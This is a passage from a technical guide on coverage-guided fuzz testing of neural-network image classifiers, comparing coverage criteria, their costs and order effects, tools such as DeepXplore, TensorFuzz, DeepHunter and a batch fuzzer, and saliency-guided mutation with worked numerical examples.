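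They suggest the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which measures the volume that the activations fill, though they accept that it would not fix the other problems. A practical drawback is that a single neuron that never changes, such as neuron 2 in the example, makes the determinant zero however much the others vary.

Causality-aware coverage uses the connections between neurons in adjacent layers as its units. A connection is covered if the test suite's activations show that one neuron influences the other. To test a connection from neuron x to neuron y, the method of Ren and colleagues first adjusts the other neurons that feed y, since some of them rise and fall with x and can make x look influential when it isn't. The method computes each of these neurons' share of the total covariance with x and shrinks its activation by that share. If two other neurons have covariances of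 0.3 and 0.1 with x, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first keeps a quarter of its value and the second three quarters. The method then recalculates y and tests statistically whether it still depends on x. Coverage is the fraction of connections that pass.

A coverage measure based on statistical tests needs many inputs, so a single input can't cover anything. A fuzzer would also have to repeat the tests for every mutated input, so the measure is better suited to evaluating a finished test suite than to guiding fuzzing.

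### Threshold, layers and pooling

A criterion is useful to a fuzzer only if it accepts some mutated inputs and rejects others. Neuron coverage with a low threshold fails because it saturates, and once the score is near its maximum, almost no input counts as new. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random MNIST images bring a digit classifier close to 100% when any positive activation counts as covering a neuron. At a threshold of 0.75, the full set of 10,000 MNIST test images reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on Pei and colleagues' three networks. On their PDF malware detectors, though, the full test set reached 100% even at 0.75.

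The settings of the other criteria matter as much. On LeNet-5, the MNIST test set scores 68.5% on KMNC with 1,000 sections and 37.2% with 10,000. On LeNet-1, the test set's boundary coverage falls from 43.3% to 8.7% if an activation has to pass the recorded extreme by a full standard deviation to count. The most practical way to check a measure is a short trial run on the actual model. The measure is too coarse if the fuzzer keeps almost none of the mutated inputs and too fine if it keeps almost all of them.

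Thresholds also require activations to be on a comparable scale. Pei and colleagues rescale each layer separately on each input, which can turn a weak activation into a strong one. For example, activations of 0.04, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become 1, 0, 0.33 and 0.67, so two neurons pass a threshold of 0.5. Learning each neuron's range from training data avoids this, but a single unusual training image can widen the range.

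The choice of layers can exclude most of a network's neurons from a coverage measure. When Pei and colleagues measured how long their tool took to reach 100% neuron coverage, they left out fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, because some neurons there were very hard to activate. They list 14,888 neurons for VGG-16, of which 9,192 (62%) are in fully connected layers according to the network's standard design.

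NLC has the opposite problem. It includes every layer, but one layer dominates the total. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total on every model they tested, and they recommend reporting each layer's score separately. It may then be impossible to rank two test suites if one scores higher on an early layer and the other on a late one.

For image models, the tester must also decide what counts as a neuron. A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights, called filters, over the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 channels of 224 × 224 values, or about 3.2 million activations. Pei and colleagues' total of 14,888 neurons for the whole network is possible only if each channel counts as one neuron, so the tester must reduce each grid to one number.

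Testers usually reduce a channel's grid of values to its average, and Ren and colleagues do the same for language models by averaging over the words or word pieces of a text. Suppose a channel's grid holds 0, 0, 0 and 0.8. Its average is 0.2 and its maximum is 0.8, so at a threshold of 0.5 the channel is active only if the tester uses the maximum. Under a criterion called filter coverage, a channel is active if more than half of its values are positive, so this one is inactive. Averaging suits features that fill the image, but a small object in one corner may barely change the average.

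### Memory, time and input order

Neuron coverage needs one yes-or-no flag per neuron. KMNC needs k flags per neuron, plus the two ends of the neuron's range. ResNet-50 has 94,059 neurons by the same kind of count, so dividing each range into k = 10,000 sections takes about 940 million flags, or roughly 118 megabytes at one bit each. NLC needs a matrix with one entry for every pair of neurons in a layer. A layer of 4,096 neurons takes about 17 million entries, which is manageable, but the first layer of VGG-16 would take about 10 trillion without pooling.

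Xie and colleagues timed the scoring of 1,000 inputs. Their times exclude the one-time pass over the training data that every criterion here except neuron coverage requires.

| Criterion | Small MNIST network | VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 0.7 s | 30 s |
| Importance-driven coverage | 1.1 s | 13 s |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1.9 s | 88 s |
| k-multisection coverage | 3.5 s | 146 s |
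| Path coverage, structure-based | 8.8 s | 120 s |
| Path coverage, activation-based | 10 s | 203 s |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 26 s | 154 s |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 60 s | 173 s |

On VGG-16, one hour would be enough to score about 118,000 inputs with neuron coverage and 21,000 with distance-based surprise. The surprise figure comes from Xie and colleagues' reimplementation and may overstate the computation time. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) presents an equivalent but faster version that cut evaluation time by up to 97%. Distance-based surprise is slow because it requires many comparisons, and 1,000 tests against 60,000 training images can mean 60 million distances. Importance-driven coverage takes little compute because it examines one layer.

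Input order affects the score for some criteria. Neuron coverage, KMNC and other criteria that count covered targets from a fixed list give the same score in any order. NLC does too if the tester computes it once over the whole suite, but adding an input can then lower the score. A variant called NLC+ prevents this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, which makes its result depend on input order.

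Kim and colleagues use one neuron and four tests to show how test order affects the result. If the activations +10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100, and the variant ignores +5 and −5 because they would reduce it to 62.5. If +5 and −5 come first, the variant keeps all four and ends at 62.5. They then shuffled real test sets 20 times. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.8% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and by 7.5% to 10.4% on ImageNet. A difference of a few percent between two suites may therefore come only from the order of the files.

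TensorFuzz's count also depends on input order, though it never falls as inputs are added. Suppose L is 1 and three inputs have single activations of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. Starting from 0, the fuzzer rejects 0.6 and keeps 1.2, for a count of two. Starting from 0.6, it rejects the other two, for a count of one. This matters little within one fuzzing run, where the inputs arrive in some order anyway, but a tester comparing two suites should fix the order or average over several shuffles.

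### Matching the criterion to the job

The definitions and costs already rule out some pairings, whatever the evidence on finding failures.

| Criterion | Preparation | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | None, apart from a threshold | A cheap first check for parts of the network that the tests never activate |
| k-multisection coverage | One pass over the training data | Checking how evenly a large suite exercises the normal range of each neuron |
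| Boundary and strong-activation coverage | One pass over the training data | Searching for inputs that push neurons beyond anything in training |
| Top-k neuron coverage | None | Networks whose layers have very different scales |
| Distance to stored activations | A trial run to set L | Guiding a fuzzer on almost any architecture, including toward new combinations |
| Surprise coverage | Stored activations for the whole training set | Building a suite that ranges from familiar to strange inputs |
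| Importance-driven and path coverage | Relevance scores for the whole training set | Classifiers where the tester wants to relate coverage to particular decisions |
| NLC | A covariance matrix for each layer | Comparing the spread of finished suites, layer by layer |
| Causality-aware coverage | Covariances, then a test for each connection | Grading a large finished suite on a few chosen layers |

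NLC and the TensorFuzz count have no maximum, so they don't suit a tester who wants to stop at a target such as 80%. Inside a fuzzing loop, a percentage matters less than quickly checking whether each mutated input adds coverage. Neuron coverage needs almost no computation for this check, but it is useful only until it saturates. Distance to stored activations takes longer to saturate, but the search slows as the corpus grows, and the tester has to choose L again for every new model.

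## Running the coverage-guided search

A coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks keeps AFL's cycle but plugs in the oracle, input limits and coverage criterion that the tester has chosen. One full run goes like this:

1. Choose seeds, usually inputs that the model handles correctly, and put them in the corpus.
2. Pick inputs from the corpus to mutate. An input with twice the energy comes up twice as often.
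3. Mutate them, for example by adding noise or changing the contrast.
4. Clip each result to the region allowed around its original seed.
5. Run the model on the clipped inputs and read out the class scores and the activations that the criterion needs.
6. Compare the activations with the coverage record and update the record.
7. Add the inputs that raised coverage to the corpus, give each an energy, and discard the rest.
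8. Apply the oracle and save each failure-inducing input with its seed and the mutations that led to it.
9. Stop when the time budget runs out, or when coverage and the number of failing seeds have both been flat for a long while. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 5 normally runs inputs in batches, because a graphics card can process a batch of images much faster than the same images one by one. *DeepHunter* started from 1,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet, and ran for 24 hours with each criterion.

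Most of the tools below differ in steps 2 and 3. The results from 2017 to 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were small and each paper compared its tool with one or two earlier ones.

### Gradient search from each seed

DeepXplore, the first of these tools, uses gradients rather than random mutation to change its inputs. Suppose two networks both label a photograph of a red car as a car. DeepXplore changes the image in small steps that raise the "car" score in one network and lower it in the other, until they disagree. The same steps are also meant to increase the activation of neurons that no test has activated yet. Pei and colleagues combined the two goals in one objective because they expected each to fail alone, since high coverage might expose few errors and a search for disagreement might keep finding the same weakness.

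DeepXplore found about one failure per second on a laptop, averaged over the 15 networks. Its tests reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random test inputs and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples. This is unsurprising, because the search was partly maximizing neuron coverage.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for a second model by using a changed label as the oracle. Their search climbs the gradient of

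obj = (s₁ + … + s_k) − s₀ + λ × (n₁ + … + n_m),

where s₀ is the score of the original class, s₁ to s_k are the scores of the k runners-up, n₁ to n_m are the activations of m chosen neurons, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. By default k is 4 and m is 10. With two runners-up and scores of 5, 3 and 2, the first part of the objective is 3 + 2 − 5 = 0. If a step changes the scores to 4.5, 3.6 and 2.2, it rises to 1.3, although the label hasn't changed yet. DLFuzz keeps such an intermediate image as a new starting point if it raises neuron coverage enough and still lies close to the original. The required rise shrinks over time, because new coverage becomes harder to find.

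Guo and colleagues gave DLFuzz and DeepXplore 20 images for each of six networks. DLFuzz produced between 135% and 585% more adversarial inputs than DeepXplore, with much smaller changes to the images. The gap was largest on VGG-16 (89 against 13) and smallest on LeNet-1 (47 against 20). On LeNet-1, DeepXplore seems to have produced one adversarial input per image, and if that is its limit, it could hardly have scored higher. The percentages would then mostly reflect how many adversarial inputs DLFuzz produces from each image. They inspected all 366 of DLFuzz's adversarial inputs and found none whose true label had changed. Riccio and Tonella's judges later gave the same tool a worse result on house numbers.

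### Random mutation with a growing corpus

TensorFuzz is closer to AFL. It adds random noise to an image, clips the result, and keeps the new image if its activations are far enough from all those already stored. Odena and Goodfellow found that picking corpus inputs uniformly at random worked acceptably, but that favoring recent additions was faster. They weight an input of age a by e^(−a). In a corpus of three inputs of ages 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so the fuzzer picks them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The idea is that an input that has just produced new activations is a good starting point for finding more, and that this advantage fades with age.

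On the classifier with the planted numerical fault, TensorFuzz found a NaN or infinite value in all ten runs. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

DeepHunter uses richer mutations, the eight image transformations described earlier. It stores whole batches of images in its corpus and schedules them in two stages. First it chooses a batch, with a probability that falls each time it has already fuzzed that batch:

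P(batch) = 1 − (times fuzzed)/γ, but never less than a minimum p.

With γ = 20 and p = 0.1, for example, a new batch has a probability of 1, a batch fuzzed five times has 0.75, and a batch fuzzed 18 or more times has 0.1. The tool then gives more mutations to the images in the batch that have more room left to change. This room is the largest total change the limits allow minus the change already made. An MNIST image with β = 0.2 can change by 0.2 × 255 × 784 = 39,984 brightness units in total. If earlier mutations have used 30,000 of them, about a quarter of the room remains, and the image gets fewer mutations than a fresh one.

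Over seven networks, *DeepHunter* raised k-multisection coverage from an average of 28.8% for the seeds to 75.8%, but neuron coverage only from 28.3% to 33.9%. Coverage can only rise as a suite grows, so these gains mostly reflect how easy each criterion is to raise. *DeepHunter* found about 19,500 failures in total when guided by neuron coverage and 54,200 when guided by a criterion that counts the least active neurons. These totals suggest that the choice of criterion matters, but they don't show whether any criterion beats unguided mutation.

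### Searching for a sequence of mutations

Random mutation wastes many runs on changes that add no coverage. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method by which game-playing programs choose moves. It divides the image into nine regions and treats mutation as a game in which one move selects a region and the next selects a change in contrast, a change in brightness or a blur for that region. The search tries a sequence of moves, measures how much coverage the result adds, and credits the gain to every move in the sequence. After 25 tries it commits to the best first move and continues from there.

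To decide which move to try next, the search gives each one the score

v + e × √(ln N / n),

where v is the average coverage gain after that move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times it has visited the position, and e is a constant. Suppose N is 25. One move has an average gain of 3 after 20 tries, and another has an average gain of 2 after 5 tries. With e = 2 the scores are 3.80 and 3.60, so the search repeats the first. With e = 3 they are 4.20 and 4.41, and it gives the second another chance.

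Demir and colleagues ran each tool until it had produced about 1,000 coverage-raising inputs or reached the time limit. On LeNet-1, with TensorFuzz's distance-based coverage, their tree-search tool added about 205 stored vectors, against 29 for their own reimplementation of DeepHunter. It also raised coverage more in most other combinations of model and coverage measure, although DeepHunter did better on LeNet-4 with boundary coverage. Only 6% to 18% of the tree-search tool's LeNet-1 inputs were failures. The experiment shows that tree search is good at raising coverage, but without the same figure for the other tools, it doesn't show whether tree search finds more mistakes.

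In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs that increase several kinds of coverage at once. They argue that the criteria conflict, because an input that pushes neurons outside their training range adds little coverage inside it, so they used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate mutations and recombines the best. They report coverage gains of about 12% on VGG-16 and 40% on the LeNet networks.

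### Trained generators

A third way to mutate an image is to train a generator to do it. *CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) uses a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to translate images between two collections and back. The researchers split each dataset in half and trained the pair to turn images from one half into images like those in the other. Translating an image to the other half and back produces a slightly altered copy, which is the mutated input. Training the generator doesn't involve the model under test, so a tester can use the same generator on several models.

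CAGFuzz then uses the image classifier VGG-19 to compare the features of each copy with those of the original, and passes the five most similar copies to the next step. In Zhang and colleagues' example, it keeps a copy that activates 35 neurons if the original activated 32. This is looser than the usual rule, because earlier inputs may already have activated all 35.

Each tool in their comparison mutated 2,000 correctly classified images per dataset, 6,000 in all:

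| Method | Errors found | Share of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CAGFuzz | 1,898 | 32% |
| DeepHunter's eight transformations | 1,319 | 22% |
| FGSM, a one-step gradient-based attack | 509 | 8% |
| DeepXplore | 72 | 1% |

The DeepHunter row comes from a reimplementation of its transformations without its scheduling. The methods also didn't share a perturbation budget, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each one changed the images.

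*AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) combined a generator with more careful choice of seeds. It builds its starting set of 100 seeds one image at a time. For each addition, it draws 20 random candidates, measures how far each is from its nearest neighbor in the set, and adds the one with the largest distance. During the run, a seed's priority rises with the new coverage and distinct failures it produces, and decays exponentially if it stops producing either.

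AdapFuzzer trains its generator against the model under test. When the generated images become too alike, the tool puts more weight on variety, and when too few cause failures, it puts more weight on fooling the model. Dan and colleagues report that swapping in their seed selection also improved several existing fuzzers. However, the generator must be trained before fuzzing starts and retrained for each new model.

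### A batch fuzzer with the specification built in

The fuzzer that Zhang and Sui published in June 2026 keeps its mutations simple so the whole fuzzing loop can run on the graphics card. TensorFuzz already ran the model on batches, but it did its mutation and coverage checks in ordinary Python code, which left the card idle.

In the new design, each row of a batch pairs a seed with its own specification. The design adds one layer before the network and one after it. The first stores the lower and upper bounds for each row and clips the input to them. The second is the oracle, which checks the scores against the output requirement and returns a yes or no for each row. Neither layer has trainable weights, and the network itself is unchanged. One forward pass therefore clips the inputs, computes the scores, exposes the activations and applies the oracle. All rows must use the same network,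 so testing three models takes three runs.

The bounds also set the step size, which in earlier fuzzers was usually a fixed number such as 0.01. The fuzzer multiplies the width of the allowed range by a scale factor s. One mode uses the average width over all input values, and the other uses each value's own width. Suppose one input may vary by 20 degrees and another by 0.2 pascals, with s = 0.1. The average width is 10.1, so the first mode takes steps of about 1 in both, which is about five times the whole pressure range. The second mode takes steps of 2 degrees and 0.02 pascals.

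An input's factor starts at s and grows each time the fuzzer picks that input, reaching 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ⁺¹ after n earlier picks. If s is 0.1, the factor is 0.19 after one earlier pick and 0.65 after nine, so the fuzzer makes larger changes to inputs it picks often.

For each batch the fuzzer draws one of three mutation operators:

| Operator | Weight | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | One or more steps that increase the model's loss |
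| Random | 0.3 | Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half a step |
| Boundary | 0.2 | Half a step up or down for every value, with random signs |

Half of all batches therefore use what is essentially a gradient-based attack.

### One iteration, with energies

The fuzzer gives an input 100 points of energy for violating its specification and 10 for activating a neuron that no earlier input had activated, or 110 for both. An input that does neither doesn't enter the corpus. The minimum energy is 0.1.

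Suppose the corpus holds a starting seed A with energy 0.1 and an input B with energy 10, which the fuzzer kept because it raised coverage. The fuzzer draws inputs with replacement, with probability proportional to their energies, so each draw has a 99% chance of being B. Say it draws B three times and then selects the random operator. One of B's pixels has allowed values from 0.37 to 0.43, a width of 0.06. With s = 0.1, the step is 0.006 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003. If the pixel is at 0.428 and the noise adds 0.004, the first layer clips the result from 0.432 to 0.43.

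The forward pass gives three results. Input C violates the specification but adds no coverage, D adds coverage but doesn't violate anything, and E does neither. The corpus now looks like this:

| Input | Energy | Chance on the next draw |
|---|---|---|
| A (starting seed) | 0.1 | 0.08% |
| B (parent) | 10 | 8.3% |
| C (violation) | 100 | 83.3% |
| D (new coverage) | 10 | 8.3% |
| E | discarded | 0 |

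C has about a five in six chance of being picked next, but the fuzzer could still draw B or D. If C had also raised coverage, its energy would have been 110 and its chance 84.6%, so with these settings coverage barely affects which input comes next once there is a violation. After nine more violations like C, the ten violating inputs would hold 98% of the energy, and the search would spend nearly all its time making new versions of failures it had already found.

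### What the speed figures show

Zhang and Sui compared their fuzzer with their own baseline, which processes one input at a time with a fixed step. The baseline had 60 seconds for each specification, while the batch fuzzer had 60 seconds for all of a model's specifications together. The table gives the results for the mode with a separate step for each input value.

| Benchmark | Violations, one at a time | Violations, batch | Inputs per second, one at a time | Inputs per second, batch |
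|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (3 models) | 19,229 | 75,208 | 79.6 | 417.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (2 models) | 14,562 | 61,527 | 15.2 | 524.0 |
| TinyImageNet (1 model) | 16,890 | 25,274 | 10.9 | 430.7 |

Throughput rose by up to 40 times, with the largest gain on TinyImageNet. Violations rose by about 4 times on two of the three benchmarks, but by only 1.5 times on TinyImageNet. The traffic-sign gain of about 4 times is doubtful, because the paper's figures for violations over time imply that the baseline ended with about 40,600 violations rather than 19,229. The gain would then be less than twofold.

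The violation counts are also hard to interpret because nearly every input the batch fuzzer generated was a violation, so its violation count is close to its input count. On the traffic signs, it generated 417.9 inputs per second for three minutes, or about 75,200 inputs, which is almost exactly the number of violations. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives about 62,900 inputs, compared with 61,527 violations. The energy rule would produce this pattern, since a slightly altered copy of a failing input usually fails too.

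Speed alone can't explain the larger totals either. The baseline spent 199 minutes on CIFAR-100 and at its reported rate ran about 181,000 inputs, nearly three times as many as the batch fuzzer, yet it found a quarter as many violations. A likely reason is that the batch fuzzer draws from one corpus for all specifications, so it can spend more time on those that are easy to violate, while the baseline spends a full minute on each of the hard ones. The totals don't show how many different specifications each fuzzer violated, which a tester would need to know.

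None of the experiments isolates the contribution of coverage. Zhang and Sui varied the scale factor, the batch size and the step-size mode, but kept the same neuron coverage criterion and energies throughout. On the traffic signs, every configuration reached 100% neuron coverage, after which no input could earn the coverage reward, and the batch fuzzer still performed far better. They attribute the gain to throughput and caution that neuron coverage doesn't necessarily correlate with finding violations. Setting the coverage reward to 0 wouldn't isolate the effect of coverage, because inputs that raise coverage would still enter the corpus at the minimum energy. The tester would also have to remove coverage from the rule for keeping inputs.

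In experiments on CIFAR-100, the mode with one average step found about 61,000 violations with a scale factor of 0.05 and about 48,000 with 0.5, so very large steps hurt. On TinyImageNet, using a separate step for each value found 38% more violations than one average step at a factor of 0.05, but 16% fewer at 0.3. In five repeated runs, every batch size above 1 did better than one input at a time. But the number of violations per specification fell as the batch grew from 10 to 99, because each specification got fewer rounds of mutation in the same minute. A batch of 10 may therefore be better than a full one for a few important inputs.

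### Common faults

Corpus size is the first thing to check during a run, because if the corpus stops growing early, the fuzzer keeps mutating the same few inputs. When neuron coverage guided DeepHunter on ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 classifier, the corpus stopped growing after 24 batches and the run found no failures. Runs guided by the other five criteria each found between 6,100 and 7,900 failures on the same network. *DeepHunter* explains that without new corpus members, every test was a single conservative transformation away from an image the model already classified correctly, and one such transformation was rarely enough to cause a mistake.

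Demir and colleagues had the same problem on LeNet-1, where none of the fuzzers they tried found an input that raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75. When the corpus isn't growing, more time is unlikely to help, and switching to a finer coverage criterion is a better first step.

The corpus can also grow too fast. Demir and colleagues found that TensorFuzz's original distance threshold was so small for their models that every slight mutation counted as new. They had to tune it separately for each network, and the final values ranged from 9 for a CIFAR-10 model to 900 for LeNet-1. Randomness in the model can also add spurious members, since the same input may produce slightly different activations on two runs. TensorFuzz keeps these duplicates, while Zhang and Sui compare each input's hash with the hashes of inputs already in the corpus, which blocks exact copies but not near ones.

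The second fault is drift toward meaningless images. If the fuzzer applies a budget of 0.03 relative to the parent instead of the original seed, twenty successive mutations of 0.006 can move a pixel by 0.12, four times the limit. Zhang and Sui therefore store an untouched copy of the original seed with every corpus member and clip against that. Neither this nor DeepHunter's limit on pixel-moving transformations helps if the budget itself is too large, so it is worth inspecting a few corpus members from late in the run, when the mutation chains are longest.

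The third fault is spending too much time reading activations, which can take longer than running the model. At four bytes per activation, the output of VGG-16's first layer alone is 13 megabytes per image, or 1.3 gigabytes for a batch of 100, and copying it from the graphics card to main memory for every batch would slow the search badly. Zhang and Sui avoid most of this copying by reducing each channel to its largest absolute value on the card, which leaves 64 numbers per image for that layer. Tracking only the last layer or two, as TensorFuzz often does, also saves time.

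Tracking neurons can also be slow. Guo and colleagues found that DLFuzz needed 3.5 seconds per adversarial input on VGG-16, compared with 10.5 for DeepXplore. On ResNet-50, DLFuzz needed 16.7 seconds, which they attribute to the time it takes to choose target neurons from among 94,056. A tester can measure the overhead by timing a few hundred batches with and without the coverage code. If coverage doubles the time per batch, an unguided fuzzer can run twice as many inputs in the same time, so the guided one has to find twice as many failures per input to match it.

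## Steering mutations with saliency maps

Coverage guidance has to read activations for every input the fuzzer tries. Saliency guidance can require less computation, because the fuzzer can compute one map per seed, use it to choose which part of the image to change, and spend the rest of its time running the model. But narrowing the search doesn't always make failures easier to find, and the map may not accurately show what the model depends on.

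### How to compute a map

The simplest saliency map is the absolute value of the input gradient. If s(x) is the score of the predicted class, pixel i gets the value |∂s/∂xᵢ|, so a gradient of (−13, 8) gives a map of (13, 8). The map omits the sign because a mutation can either increase or decrease a pixel's value. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass.

Gradients in a deep network can differ a lot between two nearly identical images, so gradient saliency maps often look speckled. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. This takes n backward passes instead of one.

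Gradients also miss inputs whose effect has leveled off. Suppose a score equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the score would fall to 0 if x did. Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline x′, often an all-black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + ω(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dω.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives 1, which is how much the score rose. In general, the values for all pixels add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line, with one backward pass per point.

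Integrated Gradients has a drawback for fuzzing because it gives a score of 0 to any pixel that equals its baseline. With a black baseline, the entire black background of an MNIST digit scores 0, even if a faint stroke there would change the prediction.

Grad-CAM works on a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid to get a weight for that channel, sums the weighted channels, replaces negative totals with 0 and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For example, if two channels have activations (2, 0) and (1, 3) on a two-cell grid, with weights 0.5 and −0.2, the totals are (0.8, −0.6) and the map is (0.8, 0). Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass, but its maps are coarse. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels in a standard ImageNet image.

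### Turning the map into a region

A fuzzer can treat the map as a set of odds, as XMutant does when it favors features with high scores. It can also cut the map at a threshold to get a mask M, which is 1 for every pixel it may change and 0 for the rest. If δ is a proposed mutation, the new input is

x′ = clip(x + M × δ),

where the clipping enforces the usual limits.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A DNN Fuzz Testing Method Based on Gradient-weighted Class Activation Map*, choose seeds whose Grad-CAM maps show distinct features and confine adversarial perturbations to the areas with high map values. GradFuzz (2023) guides which images to mutate, not which pixels to change. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, it draws seeds evenly across classes, applies ordinary image transformations and keeps the results that raise coverage.

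Masks suit noise, patches and local changes in brightness, but not the fog, rain and motion blur that Vekariya and colleagues use. Fog in a real photo, for instance, would cover more than the traffic sign.

### When narrowing helps

A linear classifier can illustrate when it helps to confine random changes to the most important inputs. Suppose it has 784 inputs, as many as an MNIST image has pixels, and its score is their weighted sum. Of the weights, 78 have magnitude 0.05 and the other 706 have magnitude 0.005. A perfect saliency map would pick out the 78 inputs with the larger weights.

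Mutating only the strong inputs helps when the total (L2) size of the change is limited, because every change to a weak input uses up part of that limit. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a random change of L2 size 1 spread over d inputs, the standard deviation of the change in score is the length of the weight vector for those inputs divided by √d. For the whole input this is √(78 × 0.05² + 706 × 0.005²) / √784 ≈ 0.461 / 28 ≈ 0.016. For the 78 strong inputs it is 0.442 / √78 ≈ 0.050, about three times as large.

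If the total limit is replaced with the more common per-pixel budget, and each mutated input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the standard deviation is 0.1 × 0.461 ≈ 0.046 when the whole input is mutated and 0.1 × 0.442 ≈ 0.044 when only the 78 inputs are. Mutating only the 78 doesn't increase the standard deviation, because leaving a weak input alone doesn't free any budget for a strong one, but it does leave 90% of the image unchanged.

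| Limit on the change | Whole input | Only the 78 strong inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total size 1, random direction | 0.016 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 per input, random signs | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 per input, best sign for each | 0.74 | 0.39 |

The last row gives the largest possible change in score. A gradient-based attack reaches it on this classifier by moving every input in the direction that lowers the score. The many small effects then add up instead of canceling, so restricting the attack to a subset of the inputs reduces its strength by almost half.

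The benefit under a total limit also shrinks if the region includes many weak inputs. Suppose the fuzzer draws boxes around the strong inputs, and the boxes cover 60% of the image, or 470 inputs, of which 392 are weak. The standard deviation falls from 0.050 to 0.021, only about 1.3 times the value for the whole input.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Attack*, ran the comparison on a real network, the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, with a budget of 0.05 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack is black-box, so it can't compute gradients of the target. It takes the region from a separate network that detects the main object in a picture. The attack splits the region into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, tries raising and lowering each block by the full budget, and then refines the most influential block into smaller and smaller pieces. (A white-box forerunner, the Jacobian-based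 saliency map attack, picks individual pixels from a gradient map.) They ran three versions on 1,000 images:

| Where the attack may change pixels | Success rate | Average queries to the model | Success with barely visible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the salient region | 93.6% | 1,958 | 86.2% |
| Anywhere | 95.5% | 2,563 | 79.6% |
| Outside the salient region | 78.2% | 3,128 | 57.0% |

As in the linear case with a per-pixel budget, confinement didn't raise the success rate, but it cut queries by about a quarter because the attack tests blocks one at a time and has fewer to test. A fuzzer that changes the whole region at once with random noise wouldn't get this reduction.

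Dai and colleagues also confined an existing attack, Square Attack, to the same region. Its success rate fell from 98.3% to 87.5% with 3,000 queries per image, and from 99.6% to 96.0% with 10,000. But it changed about a third of the pixels instead of nearly all of them, and the images looked clearly less distorted. Restricting mutations to a salient region therefore mainly keeps mutated images close to their seeds, and a tester who limits the change to each pixel shouldn't expect it to produce more failures.

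### Aiming at neurons instead of pixels

A fuzzer can also use attribution inside the network, to find out which neurons matter for a decision. NSGen, which Huang, Sun and colleagues, in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, introduced in 2024, uses this information to decide which mutated images to keep. Before fuzzing, it finds the 15 images that activate each neuron most and has a captioning model describe what their highlighted areas have in common, such as a beak or legs. During fuzzing it does the following for each seed and its mutated copy:

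1. Use Integrated Gradients to find the neuron that contributes most to the prediction in each of 5 or 10 selected layers.
2. Put the descriptions into a sentence of the form "a photo of [predicted labels] with [descriptions]".
3. Turn both sentences into vectors with CLIP's text encoder and compute the cosine similarity.
4. Keep the mutated image if the similarity is below a threshold, which ranges from 0.71 to 0.87 depending on the dataset.

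Each run started from 1,000 seeds and stopped after 10,000 iterations or six hours. NSGen found 21.4% to 61.2% more failures than fuzzing guided by NeuraL Coverage, which Huang and colleagues treat as the best earlier criterion. But NeuraL Coverage wasn't always the strongest of their 12 baselines. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it found 7,505 failures, while TensorFuzz's distance criterion found 9,320. NSGen found 9,653, under 4% more than TensorFuzz.

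The sentences also contain the predicted labels, so a mutation that changes the label changes the sentence even if the same neurons remain the most important. This makes NSGen more likely to keep the image. On CIFAR-100, about 97% of the images it kept were failures. Part of the guidance probably comes from the oracle rather than the neurons. The descriptions may still help a person understand a failure, which a coverage percentage can't do.

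DeepFault borrows a technique from software debugging that looks for lines of code that run often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, apply it to neurons. For each neuron they count four kinds of test input: active and misclassified (af), active and correct (as), inactive and misclassified (nf), and inactive and correct (ns). One of their three measures of suspicion, Tarantula, is

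[af / (af + nf)] / [af / (af + nf) + as / (as + ns)].

Suppose the model gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong, and a neuron is active on 8 of those 10 and on 30 of the 90 correct ones. Its suspiciousness score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.33) ≈ 0.71. A neuron that is active on every input scores 0.5. A second measure, Ochiai, divides af by √((af + nf)(af + as)), where af and nf are the numbers of misclassified inputs on which the neuron is active and inactive, and as is the number of correctly classified inputs on which it is active. Ochiai gives about 0.41 and 0.32 for the same two neurons. DeepFault changes correctly classified images along the average gradient of the most suspicious neurons to make those neurons more active, moving each pixel by at most 10% of its range.

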